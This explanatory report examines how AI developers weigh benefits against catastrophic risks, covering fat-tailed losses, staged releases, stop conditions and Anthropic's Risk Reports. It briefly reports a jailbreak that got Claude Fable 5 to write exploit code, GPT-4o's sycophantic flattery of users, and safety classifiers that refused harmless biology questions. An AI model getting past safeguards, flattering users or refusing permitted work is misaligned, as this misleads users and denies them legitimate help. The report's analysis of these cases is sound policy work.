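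The worked example has one severe event, but there could be worse ones. Suppose vetted access also carries a 0.02% chance of a $500 billion loss and a 0.004% chance of a $5 trillion loss. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before but only one-fifth as likely, so the expected loss doubles each time, from $50 million to $100 million to $200 million. The net benefit of vetted access falls from $190 million to $90 million and then to −$110 million. A still larger and rarer loss would reduce it further, so the result depends almost entirely on events that have never happened.

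Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this problem can arise from ordinary statistical reasoning. People have experienced very few extreme events, so the probabilities of such events remain uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the distribution of outcomes a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster shrinks only slowly as its size increases. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the value of protection against the worst outcomes has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. Capping the possible loss makes this value finite, but the value then depends on the cap, and nobody knows how to choose it.

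Weitzman wrote mainly about the climate. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible catastrophes, but his intuition was that climate change was the most critical. He thought it would be wrong to give up cost-benefit analysis, and equally wrong to carry on as usual, in particular by treating small, uncertain probabilities as if they were exactly zero.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, proposed testing whether extreme events determine a policy by repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a geological fault people may build, and planning for a once-in-100-years earthquake gives a distance of 100 metres. If the distance soon stops changing as the city considers rarer earthquakes, the city can safely ignore even rarer ones. If the distance grows to 200 metres, then 400, then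 1,000, the extreme events are determining the policy. Vetted access fails this test with the figures above, because adding the third loss reverses the decision. But if each tenfold increase in the loss were 100 times less likely, all the larger losses together would add less than $6 million, and the decision would stand.

Nordhaus also objected to Weitzman's assumption that a catastrophe is infinitely bad. It implies that if deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, the world should pay, however tiny the chance of a collision. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus suggested treating a catastrophe as extremely bad, but not infinitely so. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms of Weitzman and found this kind the most convincing. He thought that objections to the fat tails, or to the theorem's relevance to policy, applied only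 to Weitzman's original set-up, and that he could extend it to meet them. But someone then has to choose a finite value for how bad a catastrophe is, and Millner regards that as partly an ethical question. Surveys of individuals may not settle it. He showed that a society can treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when none of its members does, because the most risk-averse few can dominate the total.

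Finite values can still justify a great deal of caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, or $10 million per life. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. At $10 million per life, a one-in-100,000 yearly chance that the flaw-finding tool leads to a million deaths has an expected cost of $100 million a year, more than half the net benefit of vetted access. A company that ignores such a possibility because it is unlikely may omit the largest item in the calculation.

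### Irreversible harm

A one-year calculation doesn't distinguish a loss the company can stop from one that will continue. Suppose the company could provide general access through its own servers or by publishing the model's weights, with either option having an estimated net benefit of $100 million in the first year. If the chance of a severe event later turns out to be 3%, either option has an expected loss of $900 million a year. If the company used its servers, it can withdraw the tool after a year. If it published the weights, it faces the same expected loss every year, or $4.5 billion over five years. The calculation therefore has to include later years and what the company could still change in them. Including these also gives waiting for better evidence a value of its own.

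Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. This is sensible, but caution can cause irreversible harm too. Weitzman noted that both greenhouse gases and heavy investment in avoiding them may be hard to undo. Delaying an AI system may cause deaths. If hospitals delay the sepsis system for a year, the patients it would have saved in that year will die.

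### Gains and losses that fall on different people

The sum leaves out who gains and who loses. General access to the flaw-finding tool might bring most of its $800 million to software companies and their customers, while the severe event would also harm hospital patients who have never heard of the tool. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but they usually don't, and after a large enough disaster they couldn't. If the company has only $5 billion, it can pay for at most a tenth of a $50 billion loss. Its own expected loss under general access is then $50 million instead of $500 million, so the option looks far better to the company than it is for everyone else.

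The simplest remedy is to calculate the net benefit for each group before adding the groups together. The company can then change the option, for example by paying maintainers to sort through the extra flaw reports. It can also give more weight to losses that fall on people who gain nothing. If those people bore $150 million of the $200 million in ordinary costs, counting their share double would lower the net benefit of general access from $100 million to −$50 million. Choosing any weight, including one, is a moral judgment, and nobody can prove that two is correct.

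Limits can protect particular people too. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, assessors consider the risk to a hypothetical person in the most dangerous position and to society as a whole. If a safety measure transfers risk to other people, they subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. For the flaw-finding tool, an equivalent would be a separate limit on the risk to any one hospital, so that no hospital could face a large risk just because the average across all organisations was small.

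### Values without a price

Some things that matter in a deployment, such as privacy, fair treatment or the freedom of outside researchers to study a model, have no market price. One way to value them is to ask people how much they would pay for them, but the answers tend to depend on how rich people are and how the interviewer words the question.

The two-step rule deals with part of the problem, because a company that treats privacy as a right never has to put a price on violating it. For values that do allow trade-offs, the company can calculate how much they would have to be worth to change the decision, and people can then debate whether they are worth that much. In the worked example, vetted access is $90 million a year better than general access. Someone who prefers general access because it lets independent researchers examine the tool would therefore have to value that freedom at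 more than $90 million a year, and would still have to address the risk limit.

### Alternatives to a single sum

Break-even analysis finds the value at which a decision would change, such as the 0.82%, the $90 million and the companion app's $500 for a year of loneliness. It takes little effort and is easy to explain, but it works best with one unknown at a time. If the probability and the size of the loss are both uncertain, each possible loss has its own break-even probability. If the event would cost $50 billion, general access is better than withholding when the probability is below 1.2%, but at $500 billion the probability must be below 0.12%.

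Multi-criteria scoring compares options without converting every benefit and harm into money. Suppose the company scores each option from 0 to 10 on benefit, safety and openness to outside researchers. General access gets 10, 2 and 8, vetted access gets 5, 8 and 4, and withholding gets 0, 10 and 0. With equal weights, general access wins with an average of 6.7, against 5.7 for vetted access. If safety counts for half the total and the others for a quarter each, vetted access wins by 6.25 to 5.5. The method makes people state their priorities openly, which is useful when they disagree. But the choice of weights can decide the result, and a safety score of 2 could represent a $50 billion disaster or a $500 billion one. A high benefit score can also offset a terrible safety score, so the company still needs a risk limit.

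Precautionary rules give priority to avoiding the worst outcome. In the strictest version, the company chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. This does not necessarily favour withholding, because the worst outcome of withholding might be an attack through a flaw that the tool would have found. Weitzman acknowledged the worry that a precautionary principle, taken too literally, would stop all progress. A narrower version applies only to severe losses above a certain probability, and is more or less a risk limit.

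Robust decision making, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as common in planning for climate and disaster risks, involves testing each option against many possible futures. The company looks for an option that does reasonably well in most of them, even if it is rarely the best. For the flaw-finding tool, a very small version might look like this, leaving the risk limit aside:

| Assumptions | Vetted access | General access | Withholding |
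|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | $190m | $100m | 0 |
| Chance of a severe event under general access is 0.5% | $190m | $350m | 0 |
| Severe event costs $10 billion | $230m | $500m | 0 |
| Severe event costs $500 billion | −$260m | −$4,400m | 0 |

One way to compare the options is by how far each can fall short of the best choice. Across these four futures, vetted access falls short by at most $270 million, withholding by up to $500 million, and general access by up to $4.4 billion. By this measure, vetted access is the safest option, and the company doesn't need to know how likely each future is to work that out. But the result depends on which futures the company includes. If it added one in which the severe event cost $5 trillion, vetted access could fall short by almost $4.8 billion, and withholding would become the safest option.

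### Where cost-benefit assessment works badly

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain settings because it doesn't account well for effects on the public good or for harms that nobody can quantify. They are not confident about the alternatives either, and describe all of these methods as largely untested for the most advanced AI.

Their criticism is right about general access to the flaw-finding tool. The $100 million net benefit is $600 million minus a very uncertain expected loss of $500 million. If that loss were ten times larger, the result would be −$4.4 billion, and if it were ten times smaller, the result would be $550 million. A figure that uncertain can't justify releasing a dangerous tool. The criticism applies much less to the sepsis system, because its errors affect patients one at a time, so hospitals can count both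 the people it saves and the people it kills.

HSE takes a middle position. For high hazards and new technologies, it treats the result of a cost-benefit analysis as only one of several considerations in reaching a judgement. A company that followed this practice would use its risk limit to rule out general access, then choose between vetted access and withholding the capability. If the chance of a severe event is 0.1%, that choice depends on whether the company has good reason to believe the event would cost less than $240 billion.

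## Releasing in stages and deciding when to withdraw

An assessment often favours an option on average but depends on a number that nobody knows well. The fifth step therefore replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. In a staged release, the company starts with a few users, in conditions where mistakes do limited damage, and measures what happens. It then widens access, keeps it the same or withdraws the capability, and decides again at the next stage with better evidence.

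### Planning a stage

Before a stage begins, the company should write down what it will measure and which results would justify widening access. It should also name its stop conditions, the results that would make it restrict or withdraw the capability. Suppose the pharmacy chain will accept a serious error in 0.1% of its medicines assistant's answers. Its plan might look like this:

| Stage | Users | Evidence | Widen if | Stop if |
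|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pharmacists, who check each answer before acting on it | Serious errors in 10,000 answers | 10 or fewer | 20 or more |
| 2 | 5% of customers | Serious errors in a random sample of 10,000 answers; follow-up calls to customers | 10 or fewer, and customers get correct advice more often than by telephone | 20 or more, or the assistant contributes to a death |
| 3 | All customers | A new sample of 10,000 answers every quarter | | Same as stage 2 |

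If the chain finds between 11 and 19 errors, it holds access at the same level while it looks for the cause and collects another sample. The stop condition balances the risk of stopping an acceptable system against the risk of letting a worse one continue. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chain would find 20 or more errors only about once in 300 trials. If the rate is 0.3%, it would find at least that many 98% of the time. A much smaller stage is much less reliable. With 1,000 answers and a rule to stop at three errors, the chain would stop the acceptable system 8% of the time and fail to stop the worse one 42% of the time.

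The second stage also tests the benefit. An assistant that makes few errors but gives no better advice than the telephone line shouldn't reach the third stage.

As with risk limits, the company should fix these numbers before it has a bad result to explain away.

Some developers already release models in stages. Under its framework, Meta may try a model on a small percentage of users before releasing it more widely. If the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than models in earlier trials, Meta first runs a preliminary risk assessment, and it adds safeguards before the trial if the assessment shows a materially higher risk. When it releases the model more widely, it reports what it learned from the trial. In the same report, Meta could also state whether the benefits it anticipated had appeared.

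### The value of waiting

Economists have long studied investments that a firm can postpone but can't easily undo. The right to decide later, called a real option, has value because the firm may learn something in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this idea to a firm choosing whether to install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait.

In the model, the firm's yearly gain from AI is its own skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, the firm has a skill of 0.8 and today's AI has a quality of 1. Next year's quality is uncertain but averages 1.8. Installing a system costs 2, and a system installed today would capture only a fifth of the improvement, reaching an average quality of 1.16. A year of full use would raise the firm's skill to 1.0. With next year's gains discounted by 5%, installing now is worth

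(0.8 × 1) − 2 + (0.95 × 1.0 × 1.16) = −0.098

A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing this year, but it raises the firm's skill to 1.2. The firm can then assess next year's AI and install it only if its quality is above 1.67, the point at which the gain covers the cost. The pilot is worth 0.117. A firm that waits without a pilot avoids that cost but doesn't gain the skill, so it needs a quality of 2.5 to justify installing, and waiting is worth only 0.014. The firm should therefore run the pilot this year and decide next year whether to install.

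The result depends on how easily the firm can upgrade. If a system installed today captured four-fifths of the improvement, installing now would be worth 0.358 and be the best choice. A pilot also has to teach the firm something it can still use when the model changes. In the first case, the learning is worth 0.223, so a pilot that cost more than that would be worse than waiting. Tewari, who works at an AI investment firm, chose the numbers for illustration. Tewari's analysis covers companies that adopt AI and leaves out harm to other people.

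A developer can use similar reasoning when it is uncertain about the risk. Suppose the company with the flaw-finding tool thinks the yearly chance of a severe event under general access is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, as in the earlier worked example, so general access still has an expected net benefit of $100 million a year. That figure would be $550 million if the chance is 0.1% and −$350 million if it is 1.9%. Vetted access is worth $190 million a year in either case.

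| Plan | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access for both years | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| Vetted access for both years | $190m | $190m | $380m |
| Vetted access, then general access if the risk is low | $190m | $370m | $560m |

The third plan is best because the company can choose again after the first year, taking $550 million if the risk is low and $190 million if it is high. But the plan assumes that the company finds out which risk estimate is right, and it would learn little from a year without a severe event. Even with general access, such a year is 99.9% likely at the lower risk and 98.1% likely at the higher one, so the company should lower its probability that the risk is high only from 50% to 49.5%. It needs to measure more frequent events, such as vetted users sharing their accounts or outside testers getting past the safeguards. Otherwise the first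 stage delays general access without improving the decision.

### The cost of delay

The benefits people miss during a stage can outweigh the value of what is learned from it. Suppose hospitals that treat 10,000 sepsis patients a year are considering the treatment system from earlier, which would prevent 300 deaths a year on balance if it works as expected. If they are cautious, they might use it for a tenth of their patients in the first year. If the system works, 270 more of the other 9,000 patients will die that year than if they had also been treated with it.

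A larger, shorter trial would result in fewer preventable deaths. If half of the patients get the system for six months, only 2,500 go without it, and 75 of them die who would have survived with it. Comparing two groups of 2,500 would also give a slightly more precise estimate than comparing 1,000 patients with 9,000. However, a harmful system could reach 2,500 patients before the trial ended, instead of 1,000. A stop condition that the hospitals check every month would reduce that number.

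Starting with a very small release makes the most sense when one mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible. When errors affect one patient at a time and doctors can detect them quickly, a long, very small pilot may do more harm than a larger one.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic believed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release the model generally. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

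The announcement contained some parts of a good stage plan. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had fixes. It also made wide release of models of this class conditional on progress on safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not name any result that would lead it to restrict or end the partners' access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. It expected other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, so it had a reason to hurry. But it also said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough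 for general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either.

One week later, Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. When a classifier detects one, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, answers instead. As a result, Fable 5 was about as good at cybersecurity as Opus 4.8, and the public got the new model's other abilities without its most dangerous ones.

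### What the restrictions cost legitimate users

Anthropic had said that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it prioritized strength. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions never switched to the older model, but the rest were concentrated among people in a few fields. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results.

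Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology questions that Fable 5 had refused were harmless. Researchers in virology, toxicology and drug development still couldn't use it for their work. Anthropic defends the launch on the grounds that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That defence is reasonable, because biologists could still use the older model and so lost little compared with no release. But they were worse off than if the release had included a way to verify researchers from the start.

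Users lost all access to the model three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

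Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique added almost nothing to the existing risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but outside experts also doubted that the danger was unusual. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often write such demonstrations to understand and repair flaws. CyberScoop reported that dozens of experts signed an open letter against the suspension.

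The government and Anthropic had not agreed on a stop condition for a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can discover it. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored very low on the first criterion. The suspension also shows that a company can withdraw a model from some users only if it can distinguish them from the rest. To restore access to the models, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

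In October, Anthropic divided access for security professionals into three tiers. The first covers defensive work, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the third gives a small group access with the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in a test of 50 tasks with the model Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 in the first tier and none in the second. A legitimate user placed in the wrong tier could therefore lose most of the benefit, so a company using tiers should measure how many users this affects.

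### Thousands of flaws and few repairs

The benefit of Glasswing depends on people repairing the flaws, and here the public evidence is much weaker. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures on 2 November:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
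| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers heard about | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them may be wrong.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a less favourable count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's ledger, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers knew about but had not fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a repair, while Garrity's 217 includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share of reported flaws with a repair is about 12% on Anthropic's count and 4%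 on Garrity's. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 4,613 entries in the two months before November but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has some interest in a harsh verdict. Many of the reports were also recent, and repairs take time. But maintainers' accounts support the criticism. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 by early November. Nineteen of those were not security flaws, and the other six were minor.

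Large companies have been able to do more with the model. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A company like that can assign paid engineers to fix its code, while volunteers have to find the time. Cornelißen also runs an AI search for flaws that checks each finding and supplies proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The project is tiny and the figure is self-reported, but it suggests that better reports help, as well as more maintainers.

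Suppose maintainers can repair 100 flaws a month but receive 300 valid reports. After six months, 1,200 flaws are unrepaired. If a better model doubles the number of reports, the backlog after six months is 3,000 and nobody is any safer. Money for checking and repairs would then do more good than wider access to the model. Yet *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a November model that is even better at finding flaws. Anthropic could make repairs part of its stage plan, for example by delaying new bulk reports to any project with more than three months' work waiting.

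### Loosening human supervision

Another way to stage a release is to loosen human supervision while keeping the task the same. Suppose a health regulator allows a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

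Acne is a sensible place to start, because mistakes are usually mild and a patient with irritated skin can stop using the cream. Supervision also changes in a sensible order, since the physician can at first prevent an error, then only correct it, and finally only notice that errors are happening.

However, the patient numbers are small. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. If they find none among 500, it could still be 0.6%. That may be acceptable for skin creams but not for drugs that can kill, so success in this pilot would be weak evidence that AI should prescribe those.

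The size of the weekly sample matters too. Suppose the system grows to 1,000 patients a week, 1% of its prescriptions are wrong, and a physician checks 20 each week. Each week's sample has only an 18% chance of containing at least one error. On average, the physician would find the first error after five or six weeks, when about 55 patients had received a wrong prescription. A sample of 200 would contain at least one error in 87% of weeks.

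Physicians may also approve a reasonable-looking prescription without much thought. A pilot could test for this by having them choose a treatment for some patients before they see the system's choice. The pilot should also base each decision to relax review on the results as well as the number of patients. For example, if physicians had to change ten of the first 100 prescriptions, the 101st should still get a full review.

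### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The update reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

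OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened other signals that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. It released the update because the results were good. The trial failed as a safeguard because it measured users' approval, which flattery increases. Running it with more users or for longer would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

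Withdrawal worked much better because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, still had the previous version and could replace the new one everywhere. Even so, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people saw the flattery within a few days. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. This kind of stop condition is useful for harms that nobody can yet measure.

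### What makes withdrawal hard

OpenAI could easily roll back its April update to GPT-4o because users had had only a few days to get used to it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the whole model from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had become attached to the model, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. Cancelling a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, avoids this problem.

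Dependence can also make people worse off after a withdrawal than they were before the release. Suppose the sepsis system reduces deaths from 2,000 to 1,700 a year, but doctors get less practice at recognising the condition. If the hospitals then withdraw the system, deaths might rise to 2,100 a year until the doctors recover their skills. Hospitals can limit the damage by having doctors treat some patients without the system throughout the release. A developer can similarly keep an older model ready, as Anthropic does when Fable 5 passes a question to an Opus model.

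A company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore get its evidence from earlier, hosted stages and treat publication as final.

Revenue gives the company a reason to delay withdrawing a product even when withdrawal is easy. Suppose a product earns $5 million a month in profit and gives customers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. It causes $8 million a month in harm, and the company pays $1 million of that out of its profit. Withdrawing the product would save society $3 million a month but cost the company $4 million. If the same executive is responsible for the product's sales and its stop condition, the executive may well ask for more evidence before stopping it. The company would do better to give someone else the power to stop the product, and to decide beforehand that access will narrow automatically while people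 debate an alarming result.

### Signs of a sham stage

A company can call a release "staged" when it has already decided to release the product to everyone. Some signs are easy to check.

The clearest sign that a staged release is not a real test is that nobody measures anything that could change the decision. A pilot will almost always look successful if it counts only sign-ups, or if its measurement improves when the product gets worse, as happened with GPT-4o. A company should be able to describe a realistic result that would count as failure, and the stage must be large enough to produce it.

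Another sign is the lack of a stop condition. "We will monitor the situation closely" does not commit the company to anything. A useful condition gives a number or an event, the action that follows and the person who must take it.

A fixed date for widening access is also suspicious. If the pharmacy chain has already announced that all customers will get the assistant on 1 March, the February results can't matter much. Setting a date for the decision is often helpful, though. Tewari warns that a pilot with no rule for ending it can become a recurring cost, and an endless pilot also keeps a useful product from everyone outside it. The chain could promise to publish its results on 1 March and to say then whether it will widen access, keep it at its current level or withdraw the assistant.

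## How AI developers make and justify the decision

For the most capable AI models, the developer usually decides whether to deploy them, under a policy it wrote itself. Of the policies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Anthropic's most explicitly requires weighing benefits against risks. Anthropic's reports of February and August 2026 show how the company has applied it.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

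Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it still listed as current in December. The report covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by a misaligned model (roughly, one that acts against its developer's intentions). After assessing these risks, Anthropic must say whether it believes the benefits justify them and, if so, why. The policy does not define a benefit or give a method for measuring one.

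Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

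Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure when it concludes that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but that its own models add little because rivals would offer similar ones anyway. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how far that comparison affected its conclusion. It must also describe the benefits of keeping its models in use or building stronger ones, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

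These extra steps make the marginal argument harder to abuse. But they require Anthropic to publish a separate analysis of benefits only when the industry-wide risk is high. When Anthropic considers that risk low, it only has to give a short explanation, so a product that does a little harm and no good could escape scrutiny.

Anthropic also doesn't write a Risk Report for each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the model's risks but not of its benefits. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, two months before the August report.

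### Benefits in the other three policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes release depend on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, works similarly. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a written argument for its safety before launching it. Both companies often describe the benefits of AI when they explain why they build it, but under these procedures a model has to pass much the same test regardless of how many lives it would save.

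Meta pays more attention to what a particular model is for, and writes down the expected benefits when it plans a release. But its risk levels depend mainly on threat scenarios, and a model stays at the same level even if the expected benefits double. The benefits help shape the release plan, but Meta has published no rule for how large they must be to justify the remaining risk.

### The February 2026 report

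Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that the company's development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". To support this, Anthropic first rates each of four catastrophic risks as low or very low, then lists the good it can do as long as it remains one of the leading developers.

Anthropic counts directing AI towards valuable uses among the benefits of its work. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific tools and literature in the previous 28 days. The company also counts its work on making safety practices easy enough for rivals to copy, such as its published methods for testing models and blocking jailbreaks, and the information it gives governments and the public about what AI can do. Anthropic adds that it would not preserve its position at all costs.

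This argument is about the company as a whole, so it can't show that any one capability is worth deploying. Suppose a company has three products. The first is worth $400 million a year to society after its costs and harms, the second is worth $100 million, and the third loses $50 million through errors and fraud. Together they are worth $450 million, so the company passes the test, even though it would be worth $500 million to society without the third product.

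Anthropic could reply that its products depend on one another, that revenue from one pays for safety research, and that a company that keeps withholding its best work may fall behind. This is partly true, but it would justify releasing almost any profitable product, because profit helps the company survive. To count its competitive position as a benefit of a particular release, Anthropic would have to show how much of that position it would lose by withholding the model. It remained a leading developer after keeping Mythos Preview from the general public, which suggests that withholding one model may weaken its position fairly little.

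The most serious gap in Anthropic's weighing of benefits and harms is its effect on AI development elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be speeding up that development, because rivals can train on its models' output, pick up its methods or attract investment after its successes. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic also sees possible advantages, such as preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It says it isn't obvious whether the overall effect is good or bad, and calls this a meaningful caveat. If the effect could be large and nobody knows whether it is positive, Anthropic hasn't shown that deployment does more good than harm.

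Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect after the February report, Anthropic will carry out its assessments for each covered model, though it may group similar ones. Taken literally, this would require a benefit assessment to compare, for example, Claude Fable 5 with the older models its users would otherwise have had.

### Higher risks and the same verdict

By August, Anthropic had raised three of its four ratings. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the verdict on benefits had not changed.

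| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other high-stakes misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
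| Passes the cost-benefit test? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic changed its misalignment rating largely because of uncertainty. It thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating after the year's incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the benefits that Anthropic listed in August. They include the company's refusal to let customers use Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, its research on model behaviour, its openness about risk, and Project Glasswing. As in February, most of these are merits of the company, and only a few result from deploying a particular capability.

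Risks can rise without changing the right decision. If the benefits were ten times the expected harm in February, the harm could double and the benefits would still outweigh it. But the February report gives no total for benefits or harms, so readers can't tell how far the risks would have to rise before Anthropic failed its own test. Anthropic accepts that the balance could shift as its models become more capable, and it could say roughly at what point that would happen.

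Anthropic already has some of the numbers needed to calculate the expected loss from deploying a model. In thezvi's account, it treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon, and other estimates are as low as 1 in 20,000. Suppose such a catastrophe killed 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 trillion, and the expected loss would be between $500 million and $200 billion a year. A model that raised the probability by 1% of its existing value would add between $5 million and $2 billion a year to the expected loss.

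That range is too wide to settle the decision, and thezvi thinks even the high estimate is too low. But the range still helps show what kind of benefit is needed. Cheaper subscriptions for nonprofits might offset the low estimate, but only something like a much faster route to new vaccines could offset the high one.

A risk rating can also rely on safeguards that aren't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic published its February rating during that period and cited the filters as one of its protections. It later found no evidence of misuse, so the rating may have been right, although one of the reasons for it was partly false.

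### The company as its own judge

Thezvi responded to the August verdict that Anthropic obviously "cannot be objective about this". The company has a large financial interest in the answer. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A chief executive who found that the company failed its cost-benefit test would be telling those investors that it should not be doing its main business.

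An interested party can still reach the right answer. The greater danger is in the choice of evidence. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes several promising examples:

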